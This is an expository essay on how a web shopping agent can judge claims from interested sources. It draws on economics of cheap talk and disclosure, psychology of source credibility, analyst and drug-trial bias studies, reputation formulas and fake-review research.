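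Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight language models in the seller's position, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Apart from one that often broke the required format, the models nearly always reported the truth plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports fell within 0.002 of that sum. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. The listener was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, so it subtracted the bias and the models gained nothing by exaggerating. Vague messages would have left them worse off, with an average loss of 0.050 instead of 0.014 at a bias of 0.12. Steady exaggeration is therefore harmless to an agent that has measured it. But the game ended after one message, so no model could respond to the discount by exaggerating more, as a seller with a website can.

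### Checkable claims and silence

In 1981, Grossman and Milgrom (in *Good News and Bad News*) each published an analysis of the other extreme, in which speakers can stay silent but cannot lie. Surprisingly, they found that speakers gain nothing by staying silent.

Suppose a laboratory has measured the battery life of five makers' headphones at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 hours. Each maker can publish or withhold its certificate but can't alter it. The agent knows the five results but not which maker got which.

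1. If every maker stays silent, the agent expects 30 hours from each. The makers at 40 and 50 do better by publishing.
2. The three silent makers now average 20 hours, so the maker at 30 publishes.
3. The remaining two average 15, so the maker at 20 publishes.
4. Only the maker at 10 is left, and its silence identifies it.

Economists call this unraveling. The agent learns all five figures, although four of the five makers would have preferred it to think their figures were better than they are.

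The argument holds only if the agent can check claims and is sceptical of makers that stay silent. If makers can forge certificates, all five will claim 50 hours. If the agent keeps expecting 30 hours from any maker without a certificate, the process stops after the first step and the agent overestimates the worst pair by 20 hours.

The agent must also know that the makers have the information. Suppose instead that half of all makers, spread evenly over the five levels, have never run the test. A silent maker could then simply have no result to disclose. Makers with certificates for 10 and 20 hours can stay silent and pass as untested, and the right estimate for a silent maker is about 26 hours. An agent that assumed 10 would treat many decent untested headphones as the worst on the market. An agent should therefore assume the worst when a maker is silent about battery life, which every maker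 measures, but not when it is silent about something like performance after three years of use.

People aren't suspicious enough when speakers leave information out. In an experiment with a simple game of this kind, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, found that senders disclosed good information and withheld bad information, and that many receivers were too trusting about what they hadn't been shown. Senders decided how much to withhold based on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average, so withholding worked. Receivers were too trusting when they got no repeated feedback, and an agent on a single shopping trip gets none either.

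A seller can also mislead by choosing which true claims to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart on which one model has the lower projected lifetime cost. Every figure could be right, and the chart could still mislead because the salesman picked it. Sellers choose claims more effectively when they know the buyer. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms that use personal data about each consumer to pick what to disclose, and shows that both sides can benefit. The outcome depends on how much the firms compete, whether they can personalise prices and whether consumers are wary of the data collection. If an agent tells a shop that its user flies a lot, the shop may send the specifications she cares about, but the agent should expect it to leave out those that would put a frequent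 flyer off.

### When rivals protect a naive agent

Some agents will not draw conclusions from what a seller leaves out. They might still learn the truth if sellers with opposite interests supply what the others omit, as opposing lawyers do in court.

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that when information is verifiable, a strategically sophisticated listener who knows which facts matter and what the parties want may not need competition between them. Competition isn't generally enough for a naive or badly informed listener. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, the listener needs less knowledge and less sophistication.

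Suppose two makers compete for one sale, and the agent believes every checkable fact they publish but never considers what they leave out. Product A has the longer battery life, and product B has the stronger hinge. A's maker publishes the battery comparison, and B's maker publishes the hinge test. Any fact that favours one product gives its maker a reason to publish it, so this agent chooses as well as one that also considers missing facts.

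Facts that hurt both makers stay hidden. If both batteries lose a third of their life with noise cancelling on, neither maker gains by mentioning it. Neither will point out that the user's old headphones are good enough. Affiliate sites are no help with this, because even if they compete over which pair she should get, they all earn money only when somebody buys.

The facts must also be checkable, because if B's maker can invent a hinge problem, the agent is only comparing one maker's cheap talk with another's. And B's maker has to know about A's faults, which is more likely for a hinge than for a fault that appears only in the factory's records. Within those limits, an agent that has read five pages from sources with the same interest would benefit from reading one from a direct rival and looking there for facts it can verify.

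### Warranties and advertising

A seller's action can be informative even when its claims are not, if the action costs more for a seller with a bad product.

A warranty is the simplest case. Suppose 5% of reliable headphones and 40% of unreliable ones fail within two years, and each replacement costs the maker $80. A two-year warranty then costs the maker $4 per reliable pair and $32 per unreliable one. If agents' trust in warranted headphones is worth $15 a pair to the maker, a maker of reliable pairs gains $11 per pair by offering the warranty and a maker of unreliable ones loses $17. Only the maker of reliable pairs will offer it, so the agent can infer reliability from the warranty without trusting the product page's claims about reliability.

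The warranty distinguishes the two makers only while the agents' trust is worth more than the warranty costs the reliable maker and less than it costs the unreliable one. If that trust were worth $40 a pair, both makers would offer the warranty. Both would also offer it if the maker of unreliable pairs expected to honour only one claim in four, because its cost would fall from $32 to $8 a pair. So the agent needs to know whether the seller will honour the warranty, and a warranty from a large retailer is better evidence than the same warranty from a seller that may be gone next year.

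Advertising can work in a similar way, as the economist Phillip Nelson proposed in the early 1970s. *Does Advertising Serve as a Signal* (Sahni and Nair, 2016) sets out the conditions. Good sellers must gain more from an ad, relative to its cost, than bad sellers do, usually because satisfied customers come back, and bad sellers must not gain by copying them. Suppose an ad costs a restaurant $10 per new diner and each visit earns it $6. If diners return four times to a good restaurant and never to a bad one, the good restaurant makes $20 per new diner and the bad one loses $4. The theory fits headphones less well because people seldom buy a second pair soon. If a single sale earns $40, an ad that costs $10 per buyer pays for itself whether or not the headphones are any good.

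Sahni and Nair tested the idea on the mobile app of Zomato, a restaurant guide, in 13 Asian cities. One group of users saw paid listings without an ad label, and another saw the same listings in the same positions with one. About 0.031% of exposures led to a call to the restaurant without the label and 0.055% with it, an increase of 77%. Visits to the restaurant's page rose from 1.10% to 1.18%, a difference that could be due to chance. Among people searching away from their usual city, who presumably knew less about the restaurants, the label raised page visits from 0.71% to 1.73%.

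This experiment used only restaurants that had already chosen to advertise on Zomato's website, so the label kept its normal meaning, which it would have lost if assigned to restaurants at random. Sahni and Nair could therefore also test whether users were right to respond to it. They looked up a random sample of restaurants two years later and found ratings for 283. Those that had advertised were rated 0.41 points higher on a five-point scale, and 0.18 points higher than non-advertisers that had started with the same rating. The 0.18-point difference is more useful for deciding how much an agent should trust the label, because it estimates what the label adds to the ratings the agent can already see. It is small, and restaurants that buy ads may also work harder at collecting good reviews.

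The 77% increase in calls is less certain than it sounds because calls were rare. The percentages correspond to about 23 calls in the group without the label and 161 in the group with it, which was four times as large. Calls are also a proxy for orders, though a reasonable one, since 81% of a sample of 1,033 recorded calls came from people who meant to buy.

### Should an agent penalise a "sponsored" label?

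*Do Sellers Benefit from Sponsored Product Listings*, a field study on a shopping app by Joo, Shi and Abhishek, found the opposite reaction in another market. Near the top of the page, shoppers preferred an organic (unpaid) listing to a sponsored one for the same product in the same position, but lower down they were indifferent. According to UC Riverside (2023), the preference holds for products that buyers have to use before they can judge them, including consumer electronics.

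The two findings are compatible. A high organic rank is evidence of quality because the platform's algorithm put the product there. A paid place lacks that evidence, though paying for it may also be a sign of quality. Suppose a top organic place has a likelihood ratio of 3, and that 30% of good pairs and 20% of bad ones advertise, so that the sponsored label has a ratio of 1.5. Starting from a belief of 0.5 that a pair is good, the agent should raise it to 0.75 for the organic listing and 0.60 for the sponsored one. It should therefore prefer the organic listing but still rate the sponsored pair above an average one. On Zomato, the first ad typically came after four organic listings, so the organic rank it replaced was weaker evidence of quality.

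An agent should therefore give a sponsored product no credit for its position. It should mark the product down only if bad products advertise more than good ones in that market. If the 30% and 20% were swapped, the right belief would be 0.40. Bad products may advertise more on Amazon, where *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024) raises the concern that relatively low-quality sponsored results replace top organic ones. It also points out that some paid placements there are labelled "Featured from Amazon brands" instead of "Sponsored", so an agent that searches only for "Sponsored" will miss them.

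Where an agent has no evidence about who advertises, neutrality is the better default. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages*, analysed an experiment in which a search engine made ads less prominent for some of 3.3 million US users. Users preferred the version with more advertising, and newer websites were more likely to advertise. An agent that skips every ad would therefore tend to miss newcomers, about which it has the least other information. (Experiments in simulated shops have measured what agents actually do with sponsored tags.)

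Another problem with a blanket penalty is that it falls only on sellers who disclose their interest, so a seller can avoid it by paying for a favourable, unlabelled article on someone else's site.

### Sellers copy whatever agents reward

That escape route is an example of a general problem. Suppose an agent has noticed that product pages include a table of test results for 80% of good headphones and 10% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio is 8, so seeing a table raises the agent's belief that a pair is good from 0.5 to 0.89. Suppose also that the agent keeps using this rule after sellers learn about it.

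A table costs almost nothing to add. Once half of the bad sellers without a table have added one, 55% of bad pairs have a table and the correct belief is 0.59. Once all of them have, tables are more common among bad pairs than good ones, and the correct belief is 0.44. The agent's belief is still 0.89. Its rule was calibrated when it was adopted, but it gave sellers a reason to add tables, and those added tables made the rule inaccurate.

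Sellers can also imitate candour by admitting a minor flaw, such as a short cable. *Strategic Argumentation* examines why a biased expert would ever use unfavourable information when the decision maker doesn't know the expert's preference. One reason is that if unbiased experts mention drawbacks, an expert who never does reveals a bias, so a biased expert may volunteer a few. The agent can guard against this by crediting only admissions that should lose the seller sales. Saying that headphones slip during a run puts off runners, but few buyers would reject a pair over a short cable if the box included an extension.

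A cue stays informative, as a warranty does, only if a bad seller would have to pay more to copy it than they would gain by displaying it. This condition becomes harder to meet as agents spread. Human shoppers follow many different rules, and fooling one shopper earns one sale. If millions of people use the same agent, one rule determines many sales, and faking a cue may be worthwhile even if it costs $10,000. Sellers can also learn the rule easily by showing the agent different versions of a page and watching what it picks. Keeping the rule secret would slow them down but not stop them.

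Imitation isn't always bad. If an agent rewards battery life as measured by a laboratory that buys its own headphones, a maker has to fit a better battery to match a good competitor. It may also tune its product to the test, but that still requires changing the product. When sellers can copy a cue without changing the product, the agent needs to keep re-estimating the cue's likelihood ratio from how purchases turn out.

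### Free text and cheap identities

Much of this theory assumes that speakers are few and stay around, and that some of their actions are expensive. Those assumptions hold less well on the web now that language models write fluent text at almost no cost and anyone can open a new shop account or review site for very little.

Signals that depended on effort are weaker now that text takes almost no effort to produce. A detailed 2,000-word review of headphones used to suggest that the reviewer had spent time with them, because inventing one took hours. An invented review now takes about as much effort as an honest one, so length and detail no longer distinguish them. Advertising and warranties hold up better as signals because they cost money.

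Generated text also makes a seller's silence harder to notice. Unraveling depends on the buyer seeing that a certificate is missing, and a seller can use a model to fill the gap with confident paragraphs about "all-day power". The agent has to look for missing checkable figures even when a page seems complete. Forged documents also move checkable claims toward cheap talk. An image of a laboratory certificate on the seller's own page proves little if anyone can generate one, so the agent would have to look up the certificate on the laboratory's site.

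Cheap identities undermine any incentive that depends on a seller's future sales. Reputation deters lying by making a lie cost the seller later sales. A brand that stands to lose $50,000 in later sales won't lie for $2,000, but a seller that can reopen under a new name for $50 will. Advertising works as a signal because of repeat business, which is worth less to a seller that plans to disappear. Such a seller must still recover the price of the ad from first sales, however.

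Hidden common ownership undermines competition, which requires speakers with opposed interests. One company can own both the shop and the "independent" site that criticises it for something trivial, or five review sites that appear to disagree about everything except the winner. The agent then sees several opposed speakers when there is only one. The cheap-talk model also fails, because it assumes that the listener knows the speaker's bias. An agent that doesn't know who owns a review site can't tell whether its "excellent" comes from a source with a bias of 0.01 or one with a bias of 0.25, in which case the word carries no information.

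## How people discount interested sources

People judge claims from interested speakers without computing likelihood ratios, and psychologists have measured how since about 1950. Most of the experiments show only that people believe the same words less when the speaker seems untrustworthy or stands to gain. In a few settings, such as drug trials and stock recommendations, researchers have also measured how biased the speakers were, so we can check whether people discounted the claims by the right amount.

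### One article, two bylines

Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale history students a booklet of four articles on topical questions, such as whether anyone could yet build a workable atomic submarine. Each article came in a version for and a version against, and each version was attributed to either a source that most students trusted or one that few did. The submarine article named either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1% had rated trustworthy. The main analysis covers the 61 students who gave their opinions five days before reading, right after reading and four weeks later.

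Immediately after reading, students moved toward the article's position in a net 23.0% of cases with the trusted bylines and 6.6% with the distrusted ones. They answered 84% of quiz questions correctly on the trusted articles and 82% on the distrusted ones, so they had taken in the distrusted articles but accepted their conclusions less often. The gap varied a lot by topic. On the future of cinemas, a gossip columnist moved slightly more students than *Fortune* magazine did.

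Four weeks later the discount had disappeared. Net opinion had shifted from its level before the reading by about 12% for the trusted bylines and 14% for the distrusted ones. Hovland and Weiss suggest that students still remembered some of the content but no longer connected it with its source unless someone asked. Later researchers had trouble reproducing this rise in belief. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues (1988) obtained it reliably when people read the message before learning that its source was untrustworthy. An agent that copies "40 hours" into its notes without the seller's name could lose the discount in the same way within a single shopping trip.

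The experiment assigned bylines to articles at random, so it can't show how strongly the students should have reacted at first. It also had no unsigned version, so we can't tell whether Oppenheimer's name made students believe an article more or *Pravda*'s made them believe it less. Sternthal, Dholakia and Leavitt (1978), in *The persuasive effects of source credibility*, found that a highly credible source can be more persuasive than a less credible one, but can also be equally or less persuasive, and that the listener's initial opinion matters.

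### Arguing against one's own interest

*Pravda* and Oppenheimer differed in expertise and reputation as well as in what they stood to gain. *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (Walster, Aronson and Abrahams, 1966) kept the speaker's reputation fixed and changed which side he took. Students read an interview in which a convicted criminal or a prosecutor argued that the courts should have either more power or less. The criminal had little influence when he argued for weaker courts, but when he argued for stronger ones he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor, or more so. Readers were therefore reacting to how his position related to his interests, which is roughly what they should do under the Bayesian account of admissions.

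Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, studied two reasons people might expect a speaker to take one side. Their participants read a politician's speech that favoured the environment over business in a dispute about pollution. Some had learned that he had a business background, which might limit what he knew or was willing to see (knowledge bias). Others had learned that his audience was pro-business, which might limit what he was willing to say (reporting bias). In both cases the speech was more persuasive when it went against what participants expected of him. A headphone reviewer who has only ever owned one brand may be sincere but has a knowledge bias, while one whose site depends on that brand's advertising has a reporting bias.

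### Correcting a number

Many product claims are numbers, and a listener can correct a number by shifting it or by giving it less weight when combining it with other evidence. In *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) worked out how people combine the two corrections. In their first four experiments, 121 undergraduates judged the value of imaginary used cars. They saw the "blue book" price (a standard figure for a car's model, age and mileage), estimates from people who had inspected the car, or both. The inspectors ranged from ordinary drivers to expert mechanics, and each was a friend of the seller, a friend of the buyer or independent.

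Students who judged the car's fair value shifted the estimates first. They treated $500 from an independent inspector as $502, $500 from the buyer's friend as $538, and $500 from the seller's friend as $459. They then averaged the shifted figure with the blue book price. If the blue book has a weight of 1, an independent expert had a weight of 4.33 and an expert who was the seller's friend had 2.77. For a car with a blue book price of $450 and an inspector's estimate of $600, the fitted weights and values give these valuations:

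| Inspector | If independent | If the seller's friend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert mechanic | $569 | $527 | $42 |
| Ordinary driver | $499 | $493 | $6 |

Expertise here increased the effect of a source's bias instead of offsetting it. The students relied heavily on the mechanic's figure, so any correction to it carried through to their valuation, whereas they gave little weight to the driver's. It makes sense to treat a headphone maker's battery figure the same way, correcting it for exaggeration but still relying on it more than on a stranger's guess.

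Students who were told to advise a buyer on the highest price to pay also gave more weight to the lower of two estimates, whoever gave it. This reflects caution about overpaying, but a researcher who recorded only their final prices could mistake it for distrust of sellers.

Participants discounted a $500 estimate by about $43 more when it came from the seller's friend than when it came from an independent inspector. Nobody can say whether that was too much, because the cars were hypothetical. Participants knew from the instructions that the friend might be optimistic, but not by how much.

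### Do physicians discount drug companies enough?

Lundh and colleagues (2017) measured the bias in research on drugs and medical devices. Their Cochrane review, *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome*, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies with other studies. Company-funded studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as the others and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Standard checks of study quality did not account for the difference, so a careful reader of the methods section would probably miss the bias.

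Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) measured the discount in *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*. They sent US internists abstracts of invented trials of three invented drugs, and 269 physicians responded. The abstracts varied in the rigour of the trial and in whether they listed company funding, National Institutes of Health (NIH) funding or no funding source. Company funding roughly halved the odds that a physician was willing to prescribe the drug, compared with NIH funding (odds ratio 0.52). If half of the physicians would have prescribed it after reading the NIH version, about a third would have after reading the company version. The effect was similar for rigorous and sloppy trials.

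A rough calculation suggests that halving the odds is about right. Suppose that half of all tested drugs work, and that an independent trial is favourable for 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't, so a favourable result has a likelihood ratio of 4. Suppose also that company funding turns 27% of unfavourable results into favourable ones, which reproduces the ratio of 1.27 in the Cochrane review. A favourable company trial then has a likelihood ratio of 2.1, about half that of an independent one. This result depends on the trials' accuracy, which is invented here. If independent trials were right 90% of the time, company funding would reduce the likelihood ratio from 9 to 2.7, and the physicians' discount would be too small.

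The comparison has other weak points. Willingness to prescribe also depends on habit and caution, and companies may simply test better drugs, as with the cancer-drug reports that Goldman cites. Jeffrey Drazen, then editor of the journal that published the experiment, argued in an editorial that readers should judge a trial by its design and data instead of its funding. The Cochrane review partly weakens his argument, because the usual checks on design did not explain the gap. The physicians' discount looks defensible, but these two studies can't establish that it was correct.

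### Large and small investors

Stock recommendations are easier to check, since anyone can look up how the stock did. Analysts at brokerages rate stocks from "strong sell" to "strong buy". They have reasons to rate stocks too highly, because positive ratings bring in more trades and companies can stop talking to analysts who criticise them. The incentive is stronger for "affiliated" analysts, whose bank handled the company's share or bond issue.

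Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, studied how traders on the New York Stock Exchange responded:

| Rating | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Buy | Buy |
| Buy | No reaction | Buy |
| Hold | Sell | No reaction |

Large traders in effect moved every rating down one step and discounted affiliated analysts further, while small traders took the ratings literally. The earlier working paper *Are Investors Naive About Incentives?* (2004) treats trades above $50,000 as institutional and those below $20,000 as individual. This is a reasonable proxy but will misclassify some investors. Only 4.6% of the 121,130 recommendations were negative. Small traders did not distinguish between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts, except for a handful of strong sells.

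Ignorance could explain part of this, because an individual may not know which bank handled a share issue. But anyone who follows recommendations can notice that almost none are to sell, and small traders did not adjust even for that. They also did not respond differently to analysts at firms that never handle share issues, who had the least upward bias.

Malmendier and Shanthikumar also tested how an investor would have done by following the ratings. Buying after every "buy" or "strong buy" and selling after every "sell" or "strong sell" would have trailed the market over a year by 4.5% with unaffiliated analysts and 17.8% with affiliated ones. Buying only on a "strong buy" and selling on anything else would have cut those shortfalls to 2.5% and 3.9%. Correcting the ratings roughly as large traders did would therefore have avoided much of the shortfall.

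The 17.8% figure probably exaggerates the effect of affiliation, because affiliated analysts mostly cover companies that have recently issued shares, and those stocks tend to do badly no matter who rates them. Among those companies, following affiliated analysts returned 11.5% over a year, following unaffiliated ones returned 13.8%, and buying all of their stocks returned 15.8%.

W. P. Carey School of Business' *Analyze this* (2006) describes another study that found the same pattern. The study covered more than 50,000 reports from 1993 to 1999. Larger traders again profited more from analysts' advice, and smaller ones seemed less aware of the conflicts of interest.

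*Wealth Transfer Effects of Analysts' Misleading Behavior* (De Franco, Lu and Vasvari, 2007) examines 50 cases from a regulatory settlement in which analysts' public statements had differed from their private beliefs. This is better evidence of deception than a stock's poor performance, because honest forecasts also fail. While the misleading statements were current, small trades were mostly purchases and large trades were mostly sales. Cases that regulators pursue are likely to be extreme, so they show that small investors can be badly fooled but not how often it happens.

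### When the adviser admits the conflict

Disclosure is the usual remedy for conflicts like these. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that it can leave the listener worse off. In the study, 147 Carnegie Mellon University students acted as estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each of six jars of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away, then guessed the value of the coins, earning more for accurate guesses. Advisers examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value.

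One group of advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The other two groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high, and in one of these the advice form stated this in large bold type. Cain's dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the averages:

| | Shared interest | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
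| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers' suggestions were $7.68 higher when they had a disclosed conflict of interest than when they shared the estimators' interest, and the estimators' guesses were $3.93 higher. The estimators therefore removed only about half of the inflation.

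Cain and colleagues offer two reasons why disclosure made the advice worse. Advisers who expect a discount may exaggerate more to offset it, as the headphone maker did in the game-theory example. They may also feel that exaggerating is more acceptable once the listener has been warned, an effect called moral licensing. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reports evidence of both from follow-up studies. The evidence for the first was less clear, because some advisers responded to disclosure by exaggerating less, for fear that an obvious exaggeration would backfire.

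The coin experiment is weaker evidence of credulity than it first appears. The jars held $18.16 on average, and the estimators who knew about the conflict guessed an average of $18.14. Students tended to undervalue the jars, so exaggerated advice pushed the average guess toward the truth, even though individual guesses were further off. The paper therefore also compares guesses with what advisers with no conflict privately believed. By that measure, disclosure raised the average error from $4.52 to $6.20. The fall in estimators' pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052).

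A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this problem by using the sale prices of four local houses, which participants could judge better. The prices averaged about $190,000. According to Cain, advisers suggested an average of $204,000 when they shared the estimators' interests, $236,000 with a hidden conflict and $255,000 with a disclosed one. This time disclosure led to a significant discount, which tended to make estimates more accurate but was still too small. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011) report in *The Limits of Transparency* that estimators again earned less when advisers disclosed the conflict.

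People correct too little for a source's bias partly because of anchoring, in which a number pulls later estimates toward it even when people know it is worthless. In an experiment that Cain describes, 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some read that the suggestion came from someone trying to make them answer too high or too low, and others read that it was random. The suggestions strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

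Disclosure can also make people more likely to follow advice they trust less. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a game in which advisers earned a prize only if the other player chose the worse of two lotteries. When advisers recommended the worse lottery without disclosing this incentive, 52% of players complied. When they disclosed it, 81% did, but those players reported trusting the advice less, so their higher compliance did not indicate greater trust. They felt pressure to help the adviser and didn't want to seem to accuse anyone of corruption. They were less likely to comply when they could choose in private or after a cooling-off period.

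Loewenstein and colleagues cite two experiments that suggest disclosure can work better, one when listeners can punish biased advisers and the other when they get many rounds of feedback. They doubt that either condition is practical where bias is hard to detect. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, add that disclosure does best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. Cain is defending his own finding, but the point is fair for medicine, where a patient rarely learns what a different doctor would have advised. The point is weaker for claims about battery life, which an owner can measure.

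In another of the 2011 experiments, people took a single piece of conflicted advice nearly at face value, whether or not the conflict was disclosed. They gave it less weight when they also heard from an adviser without a conflict. But Loewenstein and colleagues write that the second opinion helped only when people received both opinions at once, knew which adviser had the conflict, and could see that the conflicted advice was clearly biased.

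A web agent also has to decide how much to discount advice that comes with no disclosure. In the coin game, advisers inflated their private estimates by $0.82 when they shared the interests of the people they advised, $3.32 when they had a hidden conflict and $7.10 when they had a disclosed one. If half of the advisers who disclosed nothing had a conflict, the right correction for advice without a disclosure would be about $2, compared with $7.10 for advice with a disclosed conflict.

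### Which people should an agent resemble?

The large and small traders read the same ratings, but only the large traders corrected for the bias. A model that reacted exactly as the small traders did would score perfectly on a test of how closely it resembles people, but it would lose money. A standard based on the average of the two groups would describe neither. Most of the laboratory evidence also comes from students at a few American universities, who may not be typical shoppers.

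Some human reactions to interested sources have causes that don't apply to agents. A patient may accept a doctor's recommendation because refusing would be awkward, but an agent can leave a product page without offending anyone. People also forget where they read a claim, whereas an agent can store the source with it.

Human results are useful for finding distinctions that an agent lacks. If an agent gives a seller's admission of a fault no more weight than a boast, it is missing a distinction that students made in 1966. Human results also help show whether a user should delegate to an agent, since she would otherwise judge the claims herself. Suppose a user who reads ten product pages overestimates battery life by five hours on average, and an agent that reads the same pages overestimates it by three. The agent is still too trusting, but the user is better off relying on it. To make this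 comparison, researchers have to give people and agents the same claims and check their estimates against measured battery life.

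## Ratings, paid reviews and reputation systems

A reputation system collects ratings from many buyers and shows a summary to later ones, so an agent on its first visit to a shop can see how well the seller kept its earlier promises. A rating is therefore better evidence than the seller's own praise, as long as real buyers wrote the reviews and those buyers are typical of the rest, but neither condition holds reliably.

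### From counts to a probability

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, give a simple way to turn ratings into a probability. If a seller has *r* good ratings and *s* bad ones, the probability that the next sale goes well is:

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

In effect, every seller starts with one imaginary good rating and one imaginary bad one. A seller with no ratings therefore scores 0.5. A seller with 9 good ratings and 1 bad one scores 10/12, or 0.83, and a seller with 900 good and 100 bad scores 901/1,002, or 0.90. Both have 90% good ratings, but ten ratings are weaker evidence. The formula comes from the beta distribution, which also gives a likely range for each seller's true rate. The small seller's has a 95% chance of lying between 59% and 98%, and the large seller's between 88% and 92%. One more bad rating would lower the small seller's score to 0.77 and leave the large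 seller's almost unchanged.

The starting point of 0.5 is arbitrary, and it affects the ranking. If 95% of sales on a platform go well, an agent could start each seller with 19 imaginary good ratings and one bad one. The small seller then scores 0.93 and the large one 0.90, so their order reverses. Both have worse records than the platform's average, but only the large seller has enough ratings to make that convincing.

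The formula gives every rater's ratings equal weight. Jøsang and Ismail also describe a version that discounts ratings according to the rater's record. Suppose others have found a rater reliable eight times out of eight, and that rater reports nine good experiences with a seller and one bad one. Those ten reports then count as 3.6 good and 0.4 bad. The same reports from a rater without a record would have no weight.

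Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, apply the idea to a whole network. They designed the algorithm for file sharing, where malicious users were handing out fake files. Each user divides one unit of trust among the others, in proportion to how many more good downloads than bad ones each has given them. A user's score is the sum of the trust they receive, weighted by the giver's score. Because the scores depend on each other, the algorithm starts with a guess and recalculates until they settle. In every round it also gives a fixed fraction of all trust to a few users known to be honest, such as the network's founders.

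That fraction protects against fake accounts that praise each other. If nobody outside a ring of fake accounts trusts any of its members, their scores fall to zero, however many accounts there are. But if the fraction is a fifth and one outsider with a score of 0.20 gives the ring a tenth of its trust, the members end up with a combined score of 0.08, five times what they would have had without passing trust among themselves. In simulations, the algorithm still greatly reduced bad downloads when up to 70% of users belonged to a malicious group.

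The method only partly applies to shopping. It assumes that users who provide honest files also give honest ratings, but most shoppers provide nothing anyone could check. It also requires data on who rated whom, which an agent can't get from an average on a product page.

### What a good record is worth

*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) tested whether buyers pay more to sellers with a good reputation. Co-author John Swanson was a dealer in vintage postcards with more than 2,000 positive ratings and one negative. He put together matched pairs of postcard lots and randomly chose which lot in each pair to list under his usual name and which to list under one of seven new names. Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established name, which sold 63% of its lots, compared with 56% for the new names.

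The same man described and shipped everything, so better goods or service can't explain the premium, but loyal customers might. People who had rated Swanson before the experiment accounted for 24% of the bidding on listings under his usual name and 11% on listings under the new ones. The premium was also only just statistically significant.

The experiment measured the influence of reputation, but Resnick and colleagues say they can't tell whether the premium matched the risk. Their other figures allow a rough check. A buyer who would lose the whole price if a sale went wrong, and who didn't otherwise mind risk, should pay an established seller 8.1% more only if the new seller's failure rate were about 7.5 percentage points higher. On one day of eBay sales in 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no complaints received a neutral or negative rating in only 0.71% of sales. Buyers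 don't report every problem, but the gap between the two figures is wide enough to suggest that buyers penalized newcomers too heavily.

Buyers may also have been too easy on newcomers with complaints. In a second test, the experimenters planted one or two negative ratings on some of the new seller names. Those names sold 14 of 35 lots, compared with 16 of 35 for new names without negatives, and prices did not differ measurably either. Yet in the 1999 data, the share of problem sales for sellers with short records rose from 0.71% to 2.50% when there was a single earlier complaint. With only 35 pairs, the test could have missed a real effect, but Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the total score on the listing and never opened the page with the complaints, which an agent can do every time.

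### Buyers who stay silent

Ratings can mislead even when they are all honest. On eBay, about half of buyers left no feedback, and sellers received negative feedback only 1% of the time. Resnick and colleagues compare a positive rating to a polite thank-you. Buyers who also sell have another reason to be generous, since they may get a good rating in return.

Ratings can understate failed sales if dissatisfied buyers are less likely to leave a rating. In a hypothetical market where 5% of sales go badly, and 52% of satisfied buyers but only 10% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating, about half of all buyers rate and 1% of the ratings are negative. Both results roughly match eBay's figures, but the failure rate in this example is five times what the ratings suggest. Researchers can't detect the gap from ratings alone, so they would have to survey a random sample of buyers or test the goods.

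If every seller's ratings are inflated in the same way, an agent can still use them to compare sellers. But it will be too optimistic if it reads a 99% positive rating as a 99% chance that the sale will go well. Its comparisons will also be skewed if some sellers discourage complaints more effectively than others, for instance by offering a refund to anyone who stays quiet.

### Fake reviews of hotels and restaurants

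Fake reviews are hard to study because researchers must first identify them, and a good fake looks like an honest review. An extreme opinion doesn't prove that a review is fake, because honest customers are also more likely to post after a very good or very bad experience.

In *Promotional Reviews*, Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) compared reviews of the same hotels on two sites rather than judging individual reviews. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, but Expedia accepted reviews only from people who had booked a night there through Expedia in the previous six months, which made a fake much more expensive. The researchers tested whether the gap between the two sites' reviews was wider for hotels with more to gain from faking. An independent hotel with a small owner gains more from fake reviews than a branch of a chain, whose owner risks the reputation of many hotels at once.

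They estimate that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner, and that a hotel next door to such an independent hotel had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 120 reviews, including 37 with five stars and 30 with one or two.

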